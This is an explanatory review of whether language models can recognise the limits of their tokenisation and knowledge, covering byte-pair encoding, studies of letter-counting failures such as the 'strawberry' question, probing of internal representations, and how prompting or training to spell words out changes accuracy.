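# Metacognition in language models: whether they can recognise the limits of their tokenisation and knowledge

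## What are tokens, and what is metacognition in a language model?

Metacognition means assessing one's own thinking and adjusting it. A student who notices they haven't understood a chapter and rereads it is doing both. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask whether these systems can similarly predict where they will fail and switch to a method that works.

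Two limits of language models make convenient test cases for metacognition. A model reads text in chunks called tokens, so it does not receive the individual letters inside a word. It also learns its facts from training text that stops at some date and has gaps, so it cannot answer every question from memory. Models train on web pages, including plenty that explain both limits, but a model may still be unable to apply that information to itself while answering a question.

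### How a tokenizer cuts up text

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer must first convert text into numbers. The tokenizer is a fixed program that cuts text into tokens, each often a word or a piece of one, and replaces each token with its number in a long list called the vocabulary. To produce text, the model picks a number and the tokenizer converts it back. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) stress in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that the tokenizer determines how the data is represented before the model receives any of it.

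Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through a toy example with the string "aaabdaaabac". The most common pair is "aa", so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, Z, giving "ZabdZabac". It then replaces "ab" with Y, giving "ZYdZYac", and "ZY" with X, giving "XdXac". The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to five, and the vocabulary has grown from four symbols to seven.

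The toy case shows why tokens can make letters hard to count. X stands for "aaab", but the symbol itself doesn't show that it contains three a's, so a reader who sees only "XdXac" can't count the a's without knowing what X stands for.

Real tokenizers start from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, and make tens of thousands of merges based on a large sample of text. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Later models have larger vocabularies, with about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3, 200,000 in OpenAI's GPT-4o and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3.

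The merges follow frequency, so token boundaries need not match grammar or syllables. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-4o: "measurement" is a single token, "girlfriend" is "girl" plus "friend", and "organizing" is "organ" plus "izing". Rarer strings break into odder pieces. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, "tiktoken is great!" becomes "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The spaces before "is" and "great" are part of those tokens.

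Language models use tokens instead of letters mostly to reduce computation. A model writes one token at a time, and each one takes a full round of computation. Conde and colleagues count 25 letters in "The capital of Spain is Madrid" but only six tokens. Longer sequences also use up more of the limited span of text that a model can take into account at once. But with a bigger vocabulary, the model has more options to choose among in each prediction, so designers settle somewhere between single letters and whole words. Several research groups have built models that read raw bytes, and these models receive each letter of an English word separately.

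The leading commercial models still use tokens. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a new tokenizer in April 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison found that it split one long prompt into 1.46 times as many tokens as the previous version's did. When Willison looked into it, OpenAI had not confirmed which tokenizer its GPT-6 models use, but he points to a test in which they returned the same token counts as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on all 31 sample texts.

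### Where the letters of "strawberry" go

Suppose someone types "How many R's are in strawberry?" to GPT-4o. The tokenizer, which OpenAI lists under the name o200k_base, turns the question into eight numbers:

5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830, 30

The seventh, 101830, is " strawberry" with its leading space. Without the space, as at the start of a message, the word becomes three tokens: "st", "raw" and "berry". In capitals with a leading space, it becomes four. A human reader would barely notice the difference between these versions, but the model receives each as a different sequence of numbers and has to learn that they all refer to the same fruit.

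Inside the model, a token's number is used only to look up one row of a large table. The rest of the model works with that row, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of values. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains that training gives similar rows to tokens that appear in similar contexts, so the row for "cat" ends up near the row for "dog". Nobody writes spelling into the table, and the number 101830 doesn't indicate that its token contains three r's.

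A model can learn how a token is spelled only from its training text. People spell words out on web pages, make typing errors, and write in capitals, and programmers write code that splits words into pieces. Each of these puts the token near other tokens that reveal something about its letters. This is a little like hearing the word "strawberry" and having to say how many r's it has. The sound doesn't show the letters, but a person who has learned the spelling can recall it and count. Models know a great many spellings, which makes it harder to explain their miscounting only by the fact that tokens don't show letters.

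A model learns to use a token only by seeing it in training. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary includes a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a prolific Reddit user. Karpathy and Turgutlu's likely explanation is that the tokenizer's training text included a lot of Reddit, while the model's training text left those posts out. The token therefore had a row in the table, but training never adjusted its random starting values. Users who asked early GPT models to repeat the string got evasions, unrelated words and sometimes insults. Most tokens are much less extreme cases, but a rare one may still have appeared too seldom for the model to learn its spelling well.

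### Monitoring and control

The study of metacognition comes from psychology, particularly from research on how children learn. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) describe an observation from a 1979 paper by the developmental psychologist John Flavell. Children studied some material until they said they were ready for a test. The older children usually were ready, but the younger ones usually stopped studying too soon because they couldn't accurately judge whether they had learned the material.

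In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed the model of metacognition that most later researchers have used. *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)* summarises it as two levels connected in a feedback loop. The lower level does the work, such as remembering or solving. The upper level monitors that work by keeping a simplified picture of how it is going, and controls it by intervening based on that picture. As an example of monitoring guiding control, *When to look at maps in navigation* notes that learners spend more time on items they judge to be hard.

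*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Yale University and the University of California, Irvine, applies the same two terms, monitoring and control, to language models. Monitoring includes judging how likely an answer is to be right or how far a task has progressed. Control includes planning, choosing a strategy and deciding where to put more effort. The survey also divides a person's metacognitive knowledge into three kinds. Declarative knowledge is what people know about themselves as learners, procedural knowledge is how to apply a strategy, and conditional knowledge is when and why to use it.

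Psychologists also count feelings as metacognition, such as the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. The definition based on monitoring and control does not require feelings. A researcher can test whether a model's predictions about itself are correct, and whether its behaviour changes with those predictions, without knowing whether the model feels anything.

AI papers use the word "metacognition" much more loosely. Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition, and note that authors often apply the term to any model that reflects on its output and revises it. Some of the narrower definitions they collect barely overlap. Li and colleagues mean a model's ability to evaluate its own competence from its internal representations. Lu and colleagues use "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Fleig-Goldstein requires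 observable behaviour, in which the model keeps up its performance by changing strategy when the task conditions change.

In the stricter sense of metacognition, control has to respond to monitoring. A model that rereads every answer before sending it may well make fewer mistakes, but if it rereads easy and hard answers in the same way, it isn't using a judgement about its own thinking to decide how much to check. We need the stricter sense to ask whether a model recognises its limits, because a fixed routine can succeed even when the model doesn't recognise them.

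### What a letter question demands

Counting the r's in a word is a letter-level task, meaning that its answer depends on the letters inside a token. Reversing a word and finding its fifth letter are others. Working backwards from a correct answer gives five things that a model needs if it is to handle such questions reliably. (Liu and colleagues offer no such list; this one follows from how tokenizers work.)

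1. It knows how the token is spelled.
2. It knows that it reads tokens, and so does not receive the letters.
3. It recognises that the question at hand depends on letters.
4. It knows a method that works.
5. It uses that method.

The first requirement, knowing a spelling, is knowledge about a word, and the last, using a method, is an action. The three in between are the extra self-knowledge, meaning what a model can correctly state, or act on, about its own abilities, inputs and likely answers. They match the survey's three kinds of knowledge fairly well. Knowing that it reads tokens is declarative, knowing how to get round the problem is procedural, and recognising when to do so is conditional.

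The simplest workaround for this limit is for the model to write the word out with spaces between the letters and then count them. As Karpathy and Turgutlu explain, this breaks one long token into many short ones, one for each letter. Everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next step, so it then has separate letters to count.

The other common workaround is to have the model run code. When the model passes "strawberry" to a program, the tokenizer first converts the token back into ordinary text, so the program gets all ten letters even if the model never learned the spelling. The model only has to copy the word correctly. Code can therefore stand in for the first requirement, but not for the second and third, because the model has no reason to run code unless it has grounds to suspect a problem.

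A model can fail at any of these points, and the wrong answer may look the same each time. It may treat a word as though it could see the individual letters. That would be a natural mistake, since people who see letters wrote nearly all the spelling advice in its training data. It may have learned that it reads tokens but still fail to recognise that a request is about letters, because many such requests don't mention counting. Writing a sentence without the letter "e" and finding a seven-letter word for a crossword both depend on letters, while explaining what "strawberry" means does not, although the token is the same. Or the model may have everything it needs but still answer immediately, perhaps because the user asked for a single word.

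A model can also answer correctly without self-knowledge. So many people have posted the strawberry question online that a model may have memorised "three". Or a developer can train a model to spell out every word before counting, which works whether or not the model knows why it is needed. Such habits are useful and may be all a user wants for familiar questions. A lack of self-knowledge should show on a kind of letter question that the training did not cover, where the model has to work out for itself that spelling out the word would help.

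### The same steps for a missing fact

Gaps in knowledge follow the same pattern, except that the model starts without the information it needs, so it has to look the answer up or say "I don't know". When asked about the letters in a word, it has usually learned the spelling and needs to use it.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but its training text stopped at 30 September 2024, a date that Barolo cites as an example of a knowledge cutoff. Cardinals elected Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, so if someone asks GPT-5 who the pope is, it lacks the fact and fails the first requirement. The model then needs to know that its information ends at a certain date and recognise that the answer could have changed since. It could easily miss this, because its training text clearly supports the answer "Francis". It also needs to know that a web search would settle the matter or, if it can't search, that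 it should either give the name with a warning about the date or admit that it doesn't know who holds the office now. Finally, it has to do one of those things instead of just answering. A search supplies the missing fact, much as code supplies the missing letters, while saying "I don't know" only spares the user a false answer.

A model can also lack facts from well before its training cutoff. It may never have seen the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century botanist, or may have seen it once and retained nothing usable. Katyal and Fleming's account of human metacognition separates stable beliefs about one's own abilities from momentary judgements of a particular performance. "I read tokens" and "my information stops in September 2024" are stable beliefs, which a model could learn once and apply to every question about letters or recent events. No belief of that kind covers the botanist's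 birthplace, so the model would have to judge, for that one question, whether its answer is something it learned or something it is making up.

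## Why do models miscount letters in words they can spell?

A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may never have learned how its tokens are spelled. It may also know the spelling but fail to use it when it answers, or use it and still count wrongly. The remedies differ, since extra training on spelling won't help a model that already knows the letters but can't count them.

### What tokens reveal about their letters

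Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested whether models learn spellings from ordinary training text by checking whether a token's row in the model's embedding table reveals its letters. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one property off a model's internal values. For each letter, they trained a probe on equal numbers of tokens with and without that letter, then tested it on unseen tokens. They kept forms of the same word in the same set, so a probe trained on "stock" could not succeed on "stocks" just because the two rows are similar.

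GPT-J, an open model from 2021, gave the best results, averaging an F1 score of 93.7. F1 combines missed letters and false alarms in one number. On this test, guessing would score about 50 and a perfect probe 100. When the researchers replaced the rows with random values, the score fell to 48.4, so the probe was relying on something the model had learned.

Part of that knowledge seems to come from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens are adverbs has also learned something about their letters. But grammar can't be the whole source, because probes that received only grammatical categories scored 61.2 at best.

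Another likely source of spelling knowledge is that the same word can reach a model as different tokens, as "strawberry" does with and without a leading space. Misspellings add further versions, such as "d", "icion" and "ary" for "dicionary". A model that knows the letters can connect all these versions to the same word. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this by training simple word-vector models on text in which 5% of the words were split in random alternative ways. The probe score rose from 63.2 to 66.0, but it dropped to 62.3 when they split half the words. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, later varied the tokenisation while training language models and found that the models learned finer detail about spelling.

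These probes tested only whether a letter occurs in a token. To count letters, a model also needs information about how many times each one occurs, and it could encode that "berry" contains an r without encoding that it contains two.

### Why spelling comes late

People rarely write down how a word is spelled, because any reader can see it. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, compare spellings to commonsense facts, which also go mostly unstated. They express the idea with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If X is the text around a word and C is the word's sequence of letters, then

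I(X;C) = E[ log( p(x,c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ]

Here p(x,c) is the probability that a context and a spelling occur together, p(x)p(c) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated, and E is the average over the text. If they are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Cosma and colleagues argue that the value is close to zero for a model trained on tokens, even though a word completely determines its own spelling.

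Taken literally, this claim is too strong. Context helps to predict the next word, and the word determines its letters, so context must carry some information about letters. Kaushal and Mahowald's adverbs are an example. The argument works better as a point about what training rewards. A model can predict the token " strawberry" well without working out that it contains three r's, and training on ordinary text seldom penalises it for lacking that information.

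To see how this slows learning, Cosma and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 19 artificial editing tasks, none of which involved counting. Seven required changes to whole words, such as swapping or removing them. The other twelve depended on letters, and included deleting every "r" and reversing each word. The multi-letter tokens were random strings of four, six or eight letters, so a model could learn which letters they contained only by doing the tasks.

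On the letter-level tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time during training and then rose steeply. Larger vocabularies and longer tokens delayed the rise. With 8,192 four-letter tokens, a model with 45 million parameters reached the rise after 180,000 training steps. With twice as many tokens, it took 260,000. The delay grew roughly with the square root of vocabulary size times token length. This fits a theory that a model learns links between tokens and letters one by one until it has enough to work out a general rule. The rise may look sudden partly because the scoring gave no credit for nearly correct answers, though Cosma and colleagues point to earlier work in which more lenient measures shifted at about the same time.

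Their smallest model, with 10 million parameters, had not learned the letter-level tasks after 750,000 steps. When they added a one-million-parameter component that gave it each token's letters, it learned them in 77,000. Lack of access to letters was clearly a large part of why it had failed. But these models are tiny, and GPT-J's results show that a larger model trained on far more text learns a good deal about spelling. Not knowing the letters is therefore a better explanation for miscounts by small models or in rare tokens than for a leading model's miscount in the name of a common fruit.

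### Tokens or counting?

Tokenisation makes letter counting harder to learn, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) includes a short proof that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. For "st", "raw" and "berry" that is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the count of each letter in each token and add up the numbers. It would miscount if some stored counts were missing or if it added them incorrectly.

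Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, attribute the errors mainly to trouble adding up the letters. They asked eight models to list every letter in each of 10,000 words with its count. GPT-4o did best, with mistakes in 17% of the words, while most of the others made mistakes in more than half. Word frequency made almost no difference, which suggests that unfamiliar spellings weren't the main problem. The models seldom listed letters that weren't in the word. Their errors rose sharply when a letter occurred more than once, and the error rate for a letter that occurred twice was similar whether both copies were in the same token or in different ones.

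This shows that repeated letters are the difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the errors come from failed counting. Most letters in a word occur once, so a model that wrote "1" beside every letter it recognised would make much the same errors. Fu and colleagues mention this possibility.

Models can miscount letters even when they have written the word out correctly. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) quotes an answer in which a model correctly spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, wrote that it saw one R, and then concluded that there were two. This is only one example, but the error is hard to explain by a lack of spelling knowledge.

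Uzan and Pinter (2026) made a larger comparison in *CharBench*, a benchmark first posted in August 2025. They drew on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters and tested seven models, which had to reply with only a number. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o reached 89%. They were much less accurate at locating letters, averaging 44% for the position of a letter's first occurrence and 32% for its last.

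Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the words. For counting, the strongest average correlation was with the true count, at −0.31, so accuracy fell as the letter occurred more often. The correlation with the number of tokens was only −0.05. For locating letters, GPT-4o's accuracy was most closely tied to the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of about −0.25, possibly because a longer token hides the order of more letters. This pattern is weaker across all seven models, where on average the letter's position in the word mattered more than token length for first occurrences, and the word's length mattered more for last occurrences.

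The near-zero correlation with the number of tokens doesn't rule out tokenisation as a cause. The models received every word in CharBench as ordinary tokens, so comparing two-token words with three-token words can't show what would happen if a model received each letter separately. Testing that requires changing the input.

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, did so by putting delimiters between letters. They generated random strings made up of two letters, such as a's and b's, and wrote each string in four formats. In the plain format, the tokenizer groups several letters into one token. Adding spaces or commas gives each letter its own token, but the token usually includes the delimiter. Adding both quotation marks and commas gives each letter a token without a delimiter. The model either answered at once or kept a running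 count in writing. The table gives the percentage of strings in which GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly.

| Format | 10–20 letters, at once | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, at once | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

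Neither separating the letters nor keeping a running count was enough alone. With separated letters but no running count, the model got about half of the short strings right and few of the long ones. With a running count on plain text, it did even worse on the long strings. Using both raised its accuracy on short strings to 97%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers tested only with a running count, improved from 51% on long plain strings to 91% when commas separated the letters.

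Zhang and colleagues argue that models need written steps because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times they can update an internal count. Writing the count down lets the model carry it into the next step.

The experiment probably overstates how much tokenisation matters for everyday words. A token like "abaa" is rare in ordinary text, so a model has had little chance to learn its letters, whereas "berry" appears often and in many contexts.

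Models also miscount things other than letters, such as the items in a list. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted random strings more accurately than the comparison items, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although each random string took about four times as many tokens. The extra tokens therefore didn't make the task harder. The errors of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters followed patterns of their own, such as favouring even numbers. When the list had eleven items of several words each, it answered "12" 85% of the time.

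All of these studies examine only the models' answers, so they can't show whether a model that gave the wrong count had represented the right one internally.

### Looking for the count inside a model

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested letter counting in twelve open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 families. Half the models had extra training to follow instructions. Each model completed 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers divided evenly among 1, 2 and 3. The researchers took the most likely next token as the answer, so the model had one pass through its layers and no chance to spell the word out.

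Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Without instruction training, the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, and the Llama models divided their answers about evenly among the three numbers, regardless of the word. Most instruction-trained models switched between "1" and "2" and got around 40% right. A model that habitually answers "1" would do much better on ordinary words, where most letters occur once. This may help explain why Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, scored 72% on counting in CharBench, where its accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose.

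Datta and colleagues used three methods to study what happens inside a model, all of which rely on how it builds up its answer. Each token starts as a list of values, its row from the table, and each layer adds to the values at that token's position. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the values at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

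**Probes.** For each letter and each layer, the researchers trained a probe to read the letter's count from the list of values at one position. The probe was a single table of weights, W. Multiplying it by the list of values, h, gives one score for each possible count,

z = Wh

and the probe picks the count with the highest score. No word that they used to train a probe appeared in its test.

In Qwen2.5-3B, probes read the letter count within a single token with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where the model would have to combine the counts of several tokens, accuracy was still above 80%, and the other models reached that level in most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%. The probes could read the count even when the model's answer was wrong.

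These figures aren't directly comparable with the 33% for guessing, because the number of possible counts varied by letter, with fewer for letters that rarely repeat. The test was also less strict than Kaushal and Mahowald's. Its rule kept identical words apart but not forms of the same word, so a probe could have trained on "distribution" and been tested on "distributions". Still, accuracy that high across most layers and letters would be surprising if the models held no information about counts.

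Normally a model converts only its last layer's values into scores for tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's values, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. Datta and colleagues used it to track the probability of the model's final answer minus the probability of the correct one. The last layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. In the Llama model, nearly all of the effect came from the last layer's MLP, while in the Qwen model, attention and the MLP in the last two layers all contributed.

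The researchers call this suppression of the correct answer, but there is another possible explanation. They used only prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. The gap can also widen because the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct one never led. Models may simply settle on a number, right or wrong, in their late layers.

**Activation patching** tests whether changing a model's internal values changes its answer, whereas a probe shows only that the values and counts go together. The researchers ran a "clean" prompt, such as one asking for the a's in "apple", and saved the model's internal values. They then ran a "corrupted" prompt, such as one asking for the p's in "apple", and replaced one piece of the internal values with the saved piece. If the answer moved towards the clean prompt's answer, that piece helped determine it.

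They measured the movement with D, the score of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average score of the two strongest wrong ones:

restored share = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

If D is 2 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 0.5 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference. A negative share means the patch pushed the model further from the correct answer.

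Letter information reached the end of the prompt through attention in many layers, with small effects that were mostly under 5%, and no single layer carried most of it. One late attention component in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10 to 15%, which gives some support to the idea that late components suppress the correct answer. The scattered effects also suggest a simpler problem, that the model never properly gathers the count where it needs it.

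### Can the model use what a probe finds?

The probes used by Datta and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that models often compute the right answer and then fail to express it. A probe learns from many examples labelled with the correct counts, so it may find a pattern that the model's own later layers have never learned to use. The letter information might even be a by-product of grammar, as with the adverbs, and play no part when the model answers a counting question.

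A more direct test is to remove the component thought to block the answer and see whether the model then counts correctly. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tried this on a related task, counting how often "apple" appears in a list of repeated apples. With ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, although probes could read the true number almost perfectly from both models' internal representations. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to late MLP blocks in each model and concluded that these blocks overwrite a correct count.

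When Venkatesh switched off the suspect block in the 1B model, the correct answer did not appear. The model still answered 8 for lists of nine to eleven apples, and it answered 16 for twelve or fifteen. The logit lens helps explain why, as it showed that just before that block the model favoured "12" for every list from eight to fifteen apples. The model's output stage did not treat the information picked up by the probe as a count.

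The probe may not have found a count. Each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could do well by detecting the length of the prompt.

The 3B model fits Venkatesh's account better. When Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average output on lists of different words, the model counted lists of eight, nine and eleven correctly and was off by one for ten and twelve. It also counted ten apples correctly when commas separated them. At least in that model, a late component seems to interfere with a count that is close to right. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for letters, since Datta and colleagues didn't test whether removing the late components would correct the answers.

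A count that only a researcher with a probe can extract isn't part of the model's self-knowledge.

### Larger models and written reasoning

Datta and colleagues found the same failures in their 7-to-9-billion-parameter models as in the smaller ones, and suspect the cause is structural. They tested no larger models, and they used single English words. CharBench gives some reason to think that scale or better training does help, since GPT-4o counted correctly 89% of the time when replying with only a number, though it was still weakest on repeated letters.

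Current reasoning models differ in a more important way, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token still comes from one pass through the layers, so a reasoning model may be just as unreliable when it gives a count straight away. But it can also spell the word out first, which is close to the condition in which GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose to 97% on short strings. The near-chance accuracy in Datta and colleagues' tests is therefore a poor guide to how often a reasoning model will miscount when it works through a word.

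*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models answered the plain strawberry question correctly, but that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini could still get it wrong in November 2025 when the word was misspelled or replaced with a made-up one. The examples were selected from a few attempts, so they don't provide an error rate, but they suggest that some of the success on "strawberry" came from training on that question. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine advanced models on ten practical tasks, including reading maps and tables made of text characters, and found that they still struggled with details inside tokens.

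Newer models have come out since both studies. Finding out why one of them miscounts would require access to its internal values, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't give outside researchers.

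## Can a model notice that letters are hidden from it and change its method?

Models count letters much better when they first spell the word out, so a model that can spell a word but miscounts its letters already has a workaround. In his July 2024 post *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy argued that a big reason for failures like this is a lack of "cognitive self-knowledge". In one of his examples, GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier" instead of three. Leading models at the time also failed to pick the larger of 9.11 and 9.9 or to tell whether two circles overlap, though they could solve complex maths problems and recognise thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers.

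Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, didn't define the phrase, but blamed the way developers train models to answer questions, largely by having them imitate people's answers. That would explain the mistake with "barrier". Someone who writes example answers can see the letters, so they have no reason to spell a word out before counting. A model that imitates those answers also learns to reply straight away, even though it doesn't receive the letters. Karpathy thought better training could fix the problem, and pointed to Meta's work on reducing made-up facts in Llama 3.1.

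### Can't see the letters, or doesn't know to spell them?

A discussion on the forum LessWrong began with a simpler explanation. In *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, Long (2025) argued that models fail at counting letters, and at many visual puzzles, because they can't see what people are asking about. In the article's first version, Long wrote that GPT-4o could answer the strawberry question only if it had memorised that token 101830 contains three r's.

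Commenters replied that models know how words are spelled. One commenter showed that even GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, could count the r's in "strawberry" when asked to write the word one letter per line and keep a running count. The model reached the right total, although it wrote "1st R" next to the A instead of the R before it.

The same commenter got GPT-3.5 to reverse "riedenheit", a piece of the German word for contentment. Long had found that ChatGPT, which receives this piece as a single rare token, had trouble spelling or reversing it. The commenter's prompt gave GPT-3.5 seven steps: list five words containing the piece, spell each of them, spell the piece itself, number its letters, reverse the numbered list, write the letters on one line and join them up. GPT-3.5 correctly produced "tiehnedeir". It has an older tokenizer, so it may have received the string in several more familiar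 pieces, but it's striking how much of the plan had to come from a person.

Long then revised the article to accept that a model can memorise various things that lead to the right answer. Long now maintained only that a model can't count the letters in its input, which the commenters had never denied. One of them argued that even a small model can spell "strawberry" and count the r's, but won't do so on its own because it isn't aware of its limitations and doesn't expect the question to be hard. This is compatible with Long's view, which explains why a model needs such a workaround.

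The GPT-3.5 examples only partly support the commenter's view. They show that the model could spell the word and carry out the method, but not why it didn't choose the method on its own. It may have failed to recognise the problem, or its training may have favoured short answers.

### What asking for reasoning changes

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested on a larger scale whether the right prompt brings out abilities that models already have. They picked 500 English words at random and asked nine models to count a given letter in each word, decide whether a given string was part of it, count all its letters, and count its different letters. GPT-4o counted the given letter correctly in 82% of the words and scored 87 to 92% on the other tasks. The eight open models scored between 27 and 61% on counting the given letter. They scored between 50 and 73% on the yes-or-no task,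 where guessing would score 50%.

Rewording the questions made no real difference, even when Xu and Ma used an improved version from an Anthropic prompt-writing tool. They also tried four ways of asking for reasoning, including asking for written steps and taking the most common answer from several attempts, and all four worked clearly better than asking for just a number. With reasoning, GPT-4o came close to 100% on every task.

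Xu and Ma also tested models with extra training on code. These models solved the tasks when the prompt told them to write a Python program, but when given only the question, they answered in words and were often wrong. They seem to have had a reliable method that they didn't use unless told to. This may not have been a failure of judgement, though, because a model gains little by writing a program it can't run.

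Some models did better when they could answer freely than when they were told to give only a number. Xu and Ma infer that these models consciously start to reason on some questions. The scores show at most that the models sometimes write out steps without being asked. This would be metacognition in the strict sense only if they did it mainly for words they would otherwise get wrong.

Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count how often a given letter appears in a word, using examples that included written reasoning. Its accuracy at that task rose from 35 to 70%, but its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 58 to 35%, and at counting all the letters from 75 to 64%. Spelling the word out would have helped with all three tasks, so the model seems to have learned a routine for one type of question without learning that the others also depended on letters. Training on the different-letters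 task instead raised accuracy at counting a given letter from 35 to 45%, but lowered accuracy at counting all the letters from 75 to 39%.

### Right answers that come from elsewhere

Sometimes a model spells a word out because its developer told it to in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists the prompts for Claude's website and apps. In the October 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that Claude can count letters accurately only "if it writes a number tag after each requested item explicitly". Anthropic also told Claude to do this for small counts, and to warn users that it could only estimate the count in a long text unless it copied everything out this way.

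The February 2025 prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept only the method, which was to think step by step, number each letter, and only then answer. Anthropic had removed the instruction by the May 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.

When Claude 3.7 numbered the letters of a word on Anthropic's website, it was following an instruction in a prompt that the user couldn't see, so an observer might have wrongly concluded that it recognised a weakness. Anthropic notes that the website's prompts don't apply to its API, the service through which developers and researchers use the model. The same model could therefore number the letters on the website and answer immediately in an experiment.

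Breunig (2025), in *comparing system prompts across claude versions*, put the strawberry question to Claude 4, which answered correctly without the instruction. Breunig infers that Anthropic had trained the model to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Anthropic's page doesn't give a reason for the change. If Breunig is right, the model learned the habit in training, but it could still be a fixed response to requests for counting. Letter questions that don't mention counting would be a better test.

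A model can also give the right answer from memory, as the November 2025 tests with altered words suggested. In one of them, an extra r and a stray parenthesis were enough to mislead Gemini. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* also includes screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself.

A developer can also remove the limit, as happened with arithmetic. GPT-3's tokenizer split numbers according to how common they were. In Long's example, "2020" was one token but "2021" was two, "20" and "21". To add 1 to 2020, the model had to learn how these tokens were related, while other numbers were split differently. Newer tokenizers split numbers into pieces of a fixed length, typically one digit in small models and three in large ones. Splitting from the right also aligns the place values, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234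 and 567. A model with three-digit tokens still has to learn how all the numbers from 0 to 999 combine, but that is much easier than learning sums over irregular pieces. This change is part of the reason models got better at arithmetic, and they didn't need to know anything about their tokenizers to benefit from it.

Models that read bytes remove the limit for letters in much the same way. One design, the Byte Latent Transformer, groups bytes into longer or shorter stretches depending on how complex the text is, which saves some computation. Long knew of no leading model that used it, and thought the cost was the reason. Reading characters still leaves some things hidden. A model that receives each Chinese character separately can't see how many strokes are in 罐, the character for a jar.

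Another option, which takes less computation, is to keep the tokens and add information about their letters. In the spelling bee method, the row of values that represents each token includes a combined code for its first 16 bytes. For a model with about 900 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting a letter from 13% to 27%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10% to 16%. Accuracy at reversing words stayed at 0% because both versions of the model wrote the word forwards, so better access to the letters did not give the model a working method for reversing them.

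### Made-up words in 2026

A fairer test of whether models choose to spell would use unfamiliar words and no system prompt. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, run as a preliminary check for an experiment on shopping agents. The researchers tested six models on five questions, without tools. Two questions were about "raspberry", which has three r's and no w's. The others asked for the number of w's in "waspbewwy", s's in "laspbelly" and b's in "baspbebbby". Each model answered each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it set to high. The researchers also checked whether the model spelled the word out, either in its answer or in the reasoning the company made available.

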